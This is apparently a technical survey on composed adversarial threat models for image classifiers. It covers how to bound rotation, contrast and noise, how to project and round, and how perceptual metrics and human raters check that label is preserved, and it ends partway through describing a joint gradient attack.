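| Noise (ℓ∞) | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 4/255 |
| Rotation | ±π/24 (7.5°) | ±10° | ±30° | ±30° |
| Shift | 3.2 pixels | none | ±3 pixels | ±3 pixels |
| Flow | 1.6 pixels | none | none | none |
| Hue | none | −π to π | none | none |
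| Saturation | none | 0.7 to 1.3 | none | none |
| Brightness | none | ±0.2 | none | none |
| Contrast | none | 0.7 to 1.3 | none | none |
| Combination | separate intervals | separate intervals | separate intervals | shared budget |

The permitted rotation varies by a factor of four. Engstrom and colleagues chose 30 degrees to keep images visually similar to the originals. Tramèr and Boneh adopted that limit from them, as did Rowe and colleagues. Their agreement therefore reflects convention and adds no new evidence that people accept a 30-degree rotation.

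The choice of limit makes a large difference to the results. Engstrom and colleagues found that the worst rotation within 30 degrees reduced an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 24.7%. Hsiung and colleagues limited rotation to 10 degrees and measured a drop from 95.2% to 88.1% on a different network. Some of the gap comes from the search, because the first team tried 31 angles per image and the second followed gradients, but most of it probably comes from the limit.

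The hue interval in the table, −π to π, covers the whole colour wheel, so hue is effectively unbounded and the adversary may turn a red truck green or blue. When Hsiung and colleagues tested each component alone on that network, hue was the most damaging of the five components other than noise. Accuracy was 81.8% under hue changes and at least 88.1% under each of the other four. The comparison is unfair, though, because those four had narrow intervals. For ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues halved the noise bound to 4/255 but left all the other intervals unchanged.

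### Separate intervals, a shared budget or a limit on the result

Bounding each parameter by its own interval gives the parameter box. These intervals are easy to state and enforce, and they allow every transformation to reach its limit at the same time. This happens at the corners of the box, which usually produce the most distorted images.

Under the shared budget of Tramèr and Boneh, using more of one kind of change leaves less for the other. The adversary picks a number β between 0 and 1, then combines a perturbation from one set scaled down by β with one from the other set scaled down by 1 − β. In their experiments β = 0.5 means at most 15 degrees of rotation, 1.5 pixels of shift and half the noise bound. Rotation and shift don't compete with each other, because they belong to the same set. An extension of the rule to the three components of the running example would be

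$$\frac{|\theta|}{10^\circ}+\frac{|c-1|}{0.3}+\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{8/255}\le 1.$$

A rotation of 5 degrees uses half of this budget and a contrast factor of 1.09 uses another 30%. The remaining 20% allows noise of up to 1.6/255. The contrast term measures distance from 1 because a factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged.

Rowe and colleagues object that such a budget is unreasonable because a robust classifier should be no more vulnerable to noise on a rotated photograph than to noise on an upright one. This is persuasive for faint noise. If a photograph taken with a tilted camera were in the test set, the adversary could add the full 8/255 of noise to it, so it is odd to forbid that noise merely because the adversary did the tilting.

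However, the same reasoning allows too much when the transformations are alike. If a rotated photograph counts as a new original, the adversary may rotate it by another 30 degrees, and so on until it is upside down. Giving each transformation its full limit makes sense only when they affect different aspects of the image, so that applying one doesn't reduce how much of another people will tolerate.

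The case for a budget is strongest where distortions add up. Hsiung and colleagues let brightness rise by up to 0.2 and contrast by a factor of up to 1.3. Either change alone turns no value below 0.76 fully white. Raising brightness and then contrast turns everything above 0.57 white, which erases the detail in the lighter part of the picture. A contrast factor of 0.7 followed by a brightness change of −0.2 turns everything below 0.29 black.

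An adversary can still be strong under a shared budget. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model against the worse of noise and rotation with shift, and measured 65.7% accuracy on the union and 56.0% under the shared budget. For a similar model of handwritten digits, the figures were 83.8% and 62.6%. When they mixed two kinds of noise instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%, close to the equality they had proved for linear classifiers.

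Experiments by Jordan and colleagues give an idea of what the budget takes away. They attacked one model, trained against noise and flow together, under several pairs of limits:

| Noise limit (of 255) | Flow limit (pixels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% |

A shared budget with β = 0.5 would allow each transformation at half strength, which is a weaker attack than the flow alone at full strength. Applying both at full strength is a far stronger attack than applying either alone.

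The main weakness of a budget is that it requires a common scale for different transformations. There is no evidence that people find 5 degrees of rotation half as disturbing as 10, or as disturbing as a contrast change of 0.15. Even halving a single transformation is ambiguous, since half a shift can mean half the distance or half the number of positions a feature can move to. Tramèr and Boneh scale the number of positions in their theory and the distance in their experiments. A limit of 3 pixels along each axis allows 49 whole-pixel shifts, and halving the distance reduces that to 9.

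*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* has a related problem because it places a single norm bound on the changes to all six numbers of an affine map. Increasing a diagonal entry of the matrix by 0.1 moves the corner of a 32×32 image by about 1.6 pixels. Increasing a shift entry by the same amount moves the whole image by 0.1 pixels if coordinates are in pixels, but by about 1.6 pixels if they run from −1 to 1 across the image.

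A linear budget also tightens quickly as the chain grows. If three components each use a random fraction of their limits, the fractions add up to 1 or less one time in six, but with six components they do so one time in 720. Adding harmless components to a shared budget therefore removes most of the combinations that made composing worthwhile.

A compromise is to give each group of similar components its own budget, for example one for warps and one for colour changes, and to let the groups combine freely. The running example has one warp, one colour change and faint noise, so no components share a budget and this rule reduces to the ordinary parameter box.

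The remaining option is to constrain the final image, whatever the parameters were. Between consecutive attacks, Mao and colleagues compare the accumulated change with one global bound and clip or rescale it if it is too large. This works well for a chain of noise attacks. *ARMOR* (2026) applies the same kind of projection to all its attacks, including one that warps the image, so that no pixel value ends up further than ε from the original.

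Such a constraint defeats the purpose of composing transformations. If the final image has to lie within 8/255 of the original photograph, the set in the running example shrinks to the plain noise ball, because noise alone can already produce every image in that ball. Rotation and contrast might still help the attack search the ball, but they add no images to it. Clipping a rotated photograph back into the ball gives the upright photograph with faint traces along the edges, rather than a slightly rotated one, because a pixel that went from 0 to 1 is clipped to 0.031.

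Limiting a computed similarity score, such as LPIPS or SSIM, allows larger pixel changes, but an attack can't simply clip an image to meet the limit. *DASH* (2025) therefore adds SSIM to the objective. Such a penalty discourages violations but doesn't prevent them, so an attack that uses one must also discard images outside the limit.

### Projection

An attack usually improves its parameters in small steps, and any step may leave the permitted set. Projection moves the parameters back to the nearest permitted point. For a parameter box this just means clipping each number to its interval, which Hsiung and colleagues do after every step:

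$$\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha,\beta]}\big(\theta + s\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\theta \mathrm{Loss})\big).$$

Here α and β are the ends of the interval, and the step size s is 2.5(β − α)/2T for T steps. With ten steps, each step changes contrast by 0.075 or rotation by 2.5 degrees, so the search can cross either interval in eight steps.

Clipping each parameter separately doesn't enforce a shared budget. If the three fractions are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, each is within its own limit, but their sum is 2, over the budget of 1. Dividing all of them by 2 gives a permitted point, though not the nearest one. Tramèr and Boneh avoid the problem by fixing β first, which turns the budget back into a separate interval for each parameter.

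Projection in image space works on pixel values instead. For the ℓ∞ ball, it clips each value to within ε of the original and then to the range from 0 to 1. These two clips give the same result in either order, but this doesn't hold for balls in general. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) studied the ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. If an attack adds 0.5 to a pixel at 0.9, the full 0.5 counts toward that limit, but the pixel changes by only 0.1 because it can't exceed 1. Croce and Hein projected onto the intersection of the ball and the set of valid images in one exact step. The resulting attack was stronger and showed that earlier work had overestimated robustness to ℓ1 noise.

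Projecting an arbitrary image onto a composed set is difficult because finding the nearest member requires another hard search, for the angle and contrast that best fit that image. Attacks on composed sets therefore store the parameters and rebuild the image from them. The stored parameters must include the noise, and its bound must apply to the difference between the final image and the rotated, recoloured photograph. If a program measures the difference from the original photograph instead, it imposes the image constraint discussed above and removes the rotation without warning.

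### Valid pixel values

Contrast and brightness changes can push values outside the range from 0 to 1. Hsiung and colleagues clip after each such change; clipping only at the end gives different results. For example, if two pixels at 0.85 and 0.95 are brightened by 0.2 and then multiplied by 0.7, clipping after each step turns both into 1 and then into 0.70, erasing the difference between them. Clipping only at the end gives 0.735 and 0.805. No permitted parameters would give 0.70 for both pixels this way, because clipping at the end can make two different values equal only by turning both black or both white.

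For the running example, clipping after each step gives the larger set. A pixel at 0.9 becomes 1.17 under a contrast factor of 1.3. If the program immediately clips it to 1, noise can lower it to 0.969. If the program clips only at the end, noise lowers 1.17 to about 1.14, which is then clipped to 1, so noise has no effect on the brightest areas of high-contrast images. Clipping after each step is more realistic for a file that somebody edits and saves repeatedly, while clipping once is more realistic for several changes in lighting before a single exposure.

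Image files also store whole numbers from 0 to 255, while attacks work with fractions. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) defines the discretization error as the largest error from converting an adversarial image back to whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes a value by at most 0.5, but that can undo a weak attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* repaired such cases with a greedy search over whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time, and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

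In a composed set, rounding can also break the noise bound. A pixel at 102 becomes 132.6 after a contrast factor of 1.3, and noise of 8 levels can raise it to 140.6. The nearest whole number is 141, which is 8.4 levels above the recoloured pixel. The extra 0.4 is invisible, but a proof for noise of 8/255 doesn't cover it. Rounding inwards solves this by permitting only the whole numbers from 125 to 140. Rounding by gradient needs the same restriction, since it can move a value by almost a full level.

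Rounding a bound causes a similar discrepancy. The 0.031 in the table is usually treated as 8/255, but it equals 7.9 levels. If the photograph's rotation and contrast are unchanged, a saved image that strictly obeys 0.031 can differ from it by at most seven levels.

### Borders and hue

A 10-degree rotation leaves about 7% of a square image without any source pixels, and a 30-degree rotation about 15%. The rule for filling these corners is part of the threat model. Engstrom and colleagues normally filled them with black. To test whether the lost corners explained their results, they added a black border wide enough to keep the whole photograph in the frame, and trained new models on the bordered images. The worst rotation and shift still reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 6.6%, compared with 2.8% with cropping, so the loss of image content explains little of the failure.

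They also tried filling the gaps by reflecting the image at its border. Models trained with one kind of filling lost significant accuracy under the other, and training on a random mixture of both largely restored it. Tramèr and Boneh point out that black corners also reveal that an image has been rotated. A system could detect the corners and send those images to a model trained on rotations, and all others to a model trained on noise. It would do well on each kind of change separately without being robust to any combination of them.

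After rotating an image, *TSS* (2020), a method for proving robustness, blackens every pixel further from the centre than half the shorter side. The classifier only receives these round images, so it doesn't matter how the corners were filled beforehand, even if a real camera captured scenery there. This masking removes about a fifth of the pixels of a square photograph, even when there is no rotation.

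When the hue parameter's interval covers the full circle, the parameter has to wrap around, just as the shifted hue does. The transformation is identical at −π and π, so a search that reaches π should continue from −π. Clipping the parameter at π stops the search from continuing in that direction, even though the transformation changes smoothly there.

### Checks to run

The first check is to set every parameter to the value that should change nothing: zero rotation, a contrast factor of 1 and no noise. The output should equal the photograph up to rounding error. This check often reveals mistakes in the sampling grid. Some software places the coordinate −1 at the centre of the first pixel, and some places it at the pixel's outer edge. A program that mixes the two conventions samples the border half a pixel out of place, so it slightly enlarges and blurs every image even when the angle is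 zero. For the rotation from *TSS*, the output has to be compared with the blackened photograph.

The next step is to render and inspect the corners of the parameter box. The running example has four combinations of extreme angle and contrast, and each should be rendered with full-strength noise. The set used by Hsiung and colleagues has five components besides noise, which give 32 combinations of extremes, still few enough to inspect for a dozen photographs. Hue also needs some values from the middle of its interval, because its two ends are the same. Rendering exposes simple mistakes, such as a program that reads a limit of 10 degrees as 10 radians and rotates the picture by 213 degrees. It also shows where brightness and contrast together have erased the object.

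Finally, it should be possible to rebuild every adversarial example behind a reported result from the untouched photograph and the stored parameters, order, interpolation rule and border filling. The rebuilt image should match the saved one, each parameter should lie inside its interval, and the classifier should still get the 8-bit version wrong. Rebuilding catches accumulated transformations that checking the intervals alone would miss. For example, the attack by Hsiung and colleagues tries up to five orders of the components for each image, and each attempt has to start from the original photograph. If a reimplementation started from the previous attempt's output instead, five permitted rotations of 10 degrees could add up to 50, while the stored angle would still be 10.

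## Checking that the transformed images look alike and keep their label

To check whether people would still accept a transformed image as the original photograph, researchers can ask human viewers or, less reliably, use a computed measure in their place.

### Invisible, natural and correctly labelled

People often confuse three requirements. A change is invisible if viewers can't detect it even when they compare the image with the original. An altered image looks natural if viewers who see it alone take it for an ordinary photograph. A change preserves the label if viewers still name the same object. An invisible change to an ordinary photograph meets all three requirements. A visible change can produce a natural-looking image with a different label, as when a photograph of a dog replaces one of a cat. It can also preserve the label but look unnatural, as when a cat's fur is turned purple.

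Robustness is measured by taking the photograph's original label as correct for every image in the threat model, so the transformations must preserve that label, but they don't have to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) calls it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition, and assumes that its own small perturbations don't change the true class. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish a perceptual threat model, limited to changes that people can't see, from an unrestricted one, which covers any image that people and the classifier label differently. A conspicuous sticker that leaves the object recognisable belongs only to the unrestricted model.

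The table applies the three requirements to published composed threat models at their full bounds. The entries are judgements based on the bounds, except for the last "no", which human raters support.

| Threat model | Invisible | Natural | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | no | mostly | probably |
| Hsiung and colleagues | no | no | usually |
| Rowe and colleagues | no | mostly | probably |
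| Tramèr and Boneh | no | mostly | probably |
| Tramèr and colleagues (digits, noise up to 0.4) | no | no | no |

The full-circle hue changes used by Hsiung and colleagues are clearly visible, and they look natural only on things that come in every colour, such as trucks. The label usually stays correct because shape matters more than colour in telling CIFAR-10's ten classes apart. In the running example, anyone who sees both versions will notice a 10-degree tilt or a 30% darkening. Apart from its black corners, the altered image on its own could pass for a photo that was underexposed or taken with a tilted camera.

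### How SSIM and LPIPS work

SSIM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2004, compares small patches at the same position in two images. For patches x and y it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)},$$

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two patches. The factors with C₁ compare brightness, and those with C₂ compare contrast and pattern. For pixel values from 0 to 1 the usual constants are C₁ = 0.01² and C₂ = 0.03², which keep the ratio stable in dark or flat patches. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches. It equals 1 for identical images, so many papers report 1 − SSIM as a distance.

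A contrast factor of 0.7 multiplies the mean and standard deviation of every patch by 0.7. Ignoring the constants, SSIM is then (1.4/1.49)², or 0.88. The effect of noise depends on the patch. If every pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, a textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores about 0.96, while a flat one scores 0.48. This difference is reasonable because people also notice grain sooner in a clear sky than in grass. But SSIM is a poor measure of similarity when the image shifts. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes by one pixel swaps the colours and gives a score near −1, although the picture looks the same.

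For LPIPS, both images go through the same trained network, often AlexNet, an early image classifier. Each layer outputs a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each position. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, giving ĝ, and compares the lists position by position. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the distance is

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_l \frac{1}{w_l h_l}\sum_i \lVert \hat g_l(x)_i-\hat g_l(y)_i\rVert_2^2},$$

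where l runs over the layers, i over the positions in a layer, and w and h are the layer's width and height. Suppose a layer has one position and two numbers. The responses (3, 4) and (6, 8) both scale to (0.6, 0.8), so their distance is zero. The response (4, 3) scales to (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away.

The original LPIPS also multiplies each channel by a learned weight. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula with these weights and without the square root. The weights are learned from a dataset in which people judged how similar distorted image patches were to a reference, so they reflect which of two distortions looks closer to the reference, not whether anyone would notice a distortion or misname the object.

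An LPIPS value is hard to interpret without knowing the LPIPS version and the network used to compute it. Laidlaw and colleagues, using AlexNet, report an average of 1.13 for their CIFAR-10 test attacks, while the largest average in the next table is 0.005 before scaling.

### The distortion of composed attacks

Jordan and colleagues used both measures to test whether stronger composed attacks produce worse-looking images. The previous section gave accuracies for their CIFAR-10 network trained against noise and flow. The table adds the distortion, with LPIPS multiplied by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100.

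| Noise limit (of 255) | Flow limit (pixels) | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 1.79 | 36.09% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 28.20% |
| 0 | 1.6 | 5.00 | 3.63 | 24.30% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.63 | 1.56 | 22.81% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.45 | 2.57 | 22.03% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.13 | 2.75 | 9.74% |

Adding 0.4 pixels of flow to the noise lowered accuracy from 36.09% to 22.81% and LPIPS from 2.83 to 2.63, so by these measures the attack became stronger without increasing perceptual distance. With the full bounds, accuracy fell to 9.74%, but LPIPS rose to 4.13, which is 46% higher than with noise alone but still lower than with flow alone.

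The larger threat model yields less distorted images, even though it still includes every image that noise alone can produce. This is probably because the attack stops sooner. Jordan and colleagues use a loss that offers no further gain once the image is misclassified, and a little flow at the edges probably gets the attack to that point with less noise.

Jordan and colleagues also ran an attack with no fixed bounds that looks for the least distorted image with a wrong label, using LPIPS as the distance. It succeeded on every image they tried against a network trained on noise. Adding flow to noise reduced the average LPIPS by 32%, from 0.231 to 0.158. This comparison is fairer because both attacks succeed equally often. An attack that minimises LPIPS may also exploit the metric's mistakes, but 1 − SSIM, which the attack didn't minimise, fell too, by 36%. They don't state the scale of these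 values, but they call the images far less perceptible than the earlier ones, which makes sense only if they scaled LPIPS the same way for both.

An average can hide badly damaged images. If 95 images have a distortion of 2 and five have a distortion of 15, the average is 2.65, less than the 2.83 for noise alone, yet five images may be unrecognisable. The averages also come from one attack on one network, and attacking another network would produce different images from the same set. The experiment left out rotation and shift, so it can't justify a chain that includes them. Neither measure tests whether an image keeps its label, because a small change in the right place can turn one object into another.

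### Using LPIPS as the threat model

Instead of bounding parameters and measuring LPIPS afterwards, Laidlaw and colleagues bound LPIPS directly. Their neural perceptual threat model is

$$t(x)=\{\tilde x : d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The network inside d can be a separate one, such as AlexNet, or the classifier under attack. A fixed, separate network gives every classifier the same threat model, so the evaluation uses AlexNet.

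This set has no simple shape, and searching it takes more work than clipping parameters. One of their two attacks, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), approximates both the loss and LPIPS as linear near the current image. It takes the step that most increases the loss for a given LPIPS change, then moves the image back inside the limit. The other, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises

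$$\mathrm{Loss}(\tilde x)-\lambda\max(0,\,d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon)$$

and raises λ tenfold whenever the result breaks the limit. If the image is still outside after five rounds, a projection brings it back.

To find out whether LPIPS tracks what people see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them, and the workers said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different. For altered pairs, the share that they called different was:

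| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (2, 4 and 8 of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Flow | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Colour function | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Average LPIPS correlated strongly with these shares (r = 0.94) and predicted them better than Euclidean distance or SSIM did. But the correlation compares whole attacks, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts people's answers for a single image. Attacks with the same LPIPS limit can also differ in how visible their changes are. At a limit of 0.5, workers noticed 9% of the changes from one attack and 27% from the other.

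The noise results are also relevant to the running example. Workers noticed 39% of the changes at 8/255, although these were ImageNet photographs and people may see noise differently in 32×32 pictures. The study didn't combine noise, flow and colour changes, so it didn't test the assumption behind composed threat models. If people detected noise and flow independently, they would notice 1 − 0.61 × 0.63, or about 62%, of the changes that combined both at their large bounds, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

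### Fooling the metric

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an adversary can attack it too. If it gives a large distance to two images that look alike, the threat model leaves out an image that it should contain. It can also give a small distance to images that look different, in which case the threat model includes an image that may have lost its label.

Ghazanfari and colleagues demonstrated the overestimates by searching for noise of at most 0.05 per value that maximised the change in the network's responses. This noise pushed LPIPS above 0.5 for nearly every image they tried. They call it nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful because 0.05 is about 13/255 and workers in the Laidlaw study often noticed changes of 8/255. They also treat an LPIPS of 0.5 as the point where people can see a difference, but most viewers in that study missed the changes at that level.

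Their proposed remedy, R-LPIPS, relearns the channel weights with adversarial training. At each step, an attack adds noise to one of the distorted images, and training adjusts the weights so that the metric still matches the human judgement. On distortions produced by neural networks, ordinary LPIPS agreed with people 83.5% of the time, but only 68.4% when an attack altered one of the two distorted images. R-LPIPS agreed 83.0% of the time without the attack and 74.8% with it. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and in one test on colour distortions R-LPIPS did slightly worse.

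They then attacked classifiers trained to resist LPIPS-bounded changes, using a limit of 0.5 in R-LPIPS, and accuracy fell almost to zero. R-LPIPS gives noise much lower values than LPIPS does, so a limit of 0.5 probably allows larger changes than the same limit in LPIPS. The result therefore doesn't show that the classifiers fail on changes as small as the ones they were trained to resist.

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) give stronger evidence that learned metrics are fragile. They attacked DreamSim, a newer metric that combines three large networks and is trained on human similarity judgements. Its agreement with people fell from 96.16% to 0.93% under noise with a Euclidean norm of 2.0. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, that noise changes each value by only about 1.3 grey levels.

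LipSim trains a replacement network to imitate DreamSim, with layers that can never stretch the difference between two inputs. The network's output also has length 1, which guarantees

$$|d(x_1+\delta,x_2)-d(x_1,x_2)|\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

Under the same attack, its agreement fell only from 85.58% to 72.20%. However, the robustness lowers agreement on unaltered images by more than ten points, and the guarantee is too weak for composed sets. In the running example, noise alone can have a Euclidean norm of (8/255)√3072, or 1.74. This kind of distance never exceeds 2, so the guarantee allows noise to move it across nearly its whole range, even before any rotation or contrast change.

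### Projected displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, avoid perceptual networks and use labelled training images instead. The line from a ship photograph to a cat photograph is an unsafe direction, because moving far enough along it changes the true label. Their measure, projected displacement, asks how far a change δ moves the image x towards any training image x̃ of another class:

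$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,\tilde x-x\rangle,0)}{\tfrac12\|\tilde x-x\|_2^2}.$$

Changes of any size score zero if they point away from all the other classes. An even blend of x and x̃ scores at least 1, the natural limit. To save computation, Muthukumar and colleagues keep 50 representative images per class.

Expanding the squared distances shows that the condition ⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ ≤ ½‖x̃ − x‖² holds exactly when the altered image is at least as close to x as to x̃. A projected displacement of at most 1 therefore means that, in Euclidean pixel distance, the altered image is at least as close to the original as to any representative of another class. The permitted set is a convex polyhedron, so an attack can project onto it exactly, which isn't possible with an LPIPS limit.

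Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, at five strengths to ImageNet photographs. Their unsafe changes replaced a photograph with one from another class. A limit on projected displacement could exclude the typical unsafe change and still admit most of the corruptions. A limit on DreamSim did about as well, but no ℓ∞ limit could do both. However, replacing the entire photograph is an unsafe change that is easy to exclude. They also assumed that all the corruptions preserve the label, although they note that the most severe weather and digital effects remove most of the signal.

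Pixel distance also reintroduces familiar problems. Suppose that one representative of another class is a black picture. A contrast factor of c then moves x a fraction 1 − c of the way towards it, giving a score of 2(1 − c). The score is 0.6 at the running example's lowest contrast and reaches the limit at a factor of 0.5, where most photographs are still easy to recognise. Conversely, a new cat photograph may be closer in pixels to a particular ship than to any stored cat, and the set around that ship would then include the cat photograph.

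They tested leading robust ImageNet models with the noise limit and the projected-displacement limit both at 16/255. Adding the second limit to the first raised accuracy from 25% to 32% for one model and from 4% to 17% for another. They attribute the increase to excluding unsafe changes, but part of it may come from a weaker attack, since they searched under the noise limit alone and projected the images afterwards.

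### Whether people still name the image correctly

These measures don't replace asking people what they see. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) asked 349 online workers to identify handwritten digits, some of them altered. The workers correctly identified about 90% of the altered digits with less than 14.29% distortion, a slightly lower share than for unaltered digits. The alterations were designed to fool a classifier, and other changes of the same size might still fool people.

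Tramèr and colleagues looked for those changes. For each digit, their program took images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly to line up with it, and selected the closest. It then changed the original to look more like that image, staying within the noise limit. Forty raters each labelled 100 digits, half of them untouched. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. None of the untouched digits met that test, and all the raters agreed on 98 of the 100. At a noise limit of 0.3, the usual one for digits, 21% of the program's images changed label. At 0.4, 37% did, as did 88% of the images that one of the researchers edited by hand within the same limit.

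They also trained digit classifiers against a composed adversary that rotates and shifts a digit slightly before adding noise. Robust accuracy fell as the noise limit grew, as expected if larger limits allow more images that people would label as a different digit. Composition makes this problem worse, because noise too weak to change the label of an upright digit may change the label of a tilted one that already resembles another digit.

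The most direct evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who studied the 2,629 test images that fooled their best model at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each image. An image counted as valid if two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the classifier and most of the people agreed on a wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown, while the rest showed no clear object.

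Removing the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction favors the model, because nobody checked the 7,371 attacked images whose classifications were counted as correct. Some of those images may also have lost their original label, in which case the model's prediction was wrong.

The classifier's new label is sometimes reasonable even though the old one still applies. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) asked workers whether the network's labels for adversarial ImageNet photographs were relevant, and they said yes in 22.01% of cases. Large photographs often show several things, so a changed label may name another object in the picture. This should be rarer in CIFAR-10, where most pictures show one object.

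### A protocol for human validation

A study of the running example could proceed as follows. The sample sizes and thresholds are suggestions.

1. Before generating any images, write down which requirement the threat model has to meet and what result would reject it.
2. Draw 200 test photographs, 20 from each class. From each, make a version with random parameters, one at a corner of the parameter box, and worst-case versions from attacks on at least two models, including a robust one. Keep the untouched photograph as well. Random versions aren't enough: Tramèr and colleagues cite a case where noise of 16/255 gave a cat the look of a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size meant nothing.
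3. Recruit raters from outside the research team, don't tell them which images are altered, and show each rater only one version of any photograph. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) instead showed each of its 330 participants five versions of the same ten photographs. That suits its question, which was whether people can detect noise, but in a naming test the clean version would give away the answer.
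4. For label preservation, ask "What is this?" and offer the ten classes, a "can't tell" option and a confidence rating. For invisibility, show pairs and ask whether they differ, with some identical pairs mixed in. For naturalness, show one image and ask whether it looks like an ordinary photograph.
5. Collect ten answers per image, and reject an image if fewer than seven give the original label. Apply the same rule to the untouched photographs.
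6. Tighten the bounds if the rejection rate for any altered group exceeds the rate for untouched photographs by more than two percentage points. Then repeat the test on new photographs.

The wording in step 4 matters because people can often guess a classifier's mistake. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) showed people images of altered digits and asked which digit they thought the machine had seen, and 89% of participants picked the machine's answer more often than chance. If step 4 asked what the machine saw, some recognisable images would therefore count as failures.

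The baseline in step 5 is needed because people also mislabel some clean CIFAR-10 images. Sharif and colleagues measured 91% accuracy. If errors were independent, a rule requiring four correct answers out of five would reject about 7% of untouched photographs, while a rule requiring seven out of ten would reject fewer than 1%. Real errors cluster on difficult photographs, so the measured baseline will probably be higher than these estimates.

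If raters reject none of 200 random versions, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. No similar bound applies to the worst-case versions, because a stronger attack, or the same attack on a different model, may find images that the first attack missed. Raters should therefore check a new sample of worst-case versions whenever the attack or the model changes.

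## Searching the composed set for an image that fools the model

An attack on a composed set searches for parameters that turn the photograph into an image the model misclassifies. In the running example, it has to find an angle, a contrast factor and 3,072 noise values that together change the model's predicted label.

### What an optimiser gains from parameters

An attack can find a rotation far more easily by adjusting an angle than by adjusting pixel values separately. The image halfway between a photograph and its rotated copy, in pixel values, is a double exposure that shows both at half strength. Adjusting the angle passes only through smaller rotations, all of which the threat model permits.

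Combining several kinds of parameter also helps because, as Jordan and colleagues note, noise still works in the flat areas where flow is weak.

### Gradients for the running example

Write r = R_θ(x) for the rotated photograph, y = clip(c r) for the recoloured one and z = clip(y + δ) for the final image. One backward pass through the classifier gives g_i, the rate at which the loss changes with the i-th value of z. For values that neither clip affects, the chain rule then gives the derivative for each parameter:

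$$\frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial \delta_i}=g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial c}=\sum_i g_i\,r_i,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathrm{Loss}}{\partial \theta}=c\sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

A clipped value contributes nothing. If the contrast change has already pushed a pixel past 1, slightly more contrast leaves it at 1.

The derivative of r_i follows from inverse mapping. With positions measured from the image centre, the output pixel at (a, b) reads the source at

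$$u = a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta,\qquad v = -a\sin\theta + b\cos\theta.$$

Differentiating gives du/dθ = v and dv/dθ = −u, so

$$\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial \theta} = v\,I_u - u\,I_v,$$

where I_u and I_v are the horizontal and vertical slopes of the interpolated photograph at that position. Take a pixel 12 pixels directly above or below the centre, on an edge where brightness changes by 0.5 per pixel from left to right. Its value changes at a rate of 6 per radian, or about 0.105 per degree. One degree of rotation therefore moves this pixel more than three times as far as the noise bound allows.

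The formulas also suggest why noise is usually the strongest component. Suppose every g_i has size 1 and a random sign. Noise can match each sign separately, which raises the loss by about 3,072 × 0.031, or 96. A contrast change of 0.3 on pixels at 0.5 moves them all by 0.15 in the same direction, so most contributions cancel and the typical gain is about 0.15 × √3072, or 8. Rotation is limited in the same way, since one angle controls every pixel. But these are linear estimates, so they are of little use for predicting the loss after a rotation of several degrees.

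### The joint attack

The joint attack adjusts all 3,074 parameters at once. The step sizes and counts below are suggestions.

1. Initialise. Draw the angle, the contrast factor and every noise value at random from their intervals.
2. Apply. Build the image from the untouched photograph and classify it. If the label is wrong, store the parameters and stop.
3. Differentiate. Compute the loss and run one backward pass, which gives all 3,074 derivatives together.
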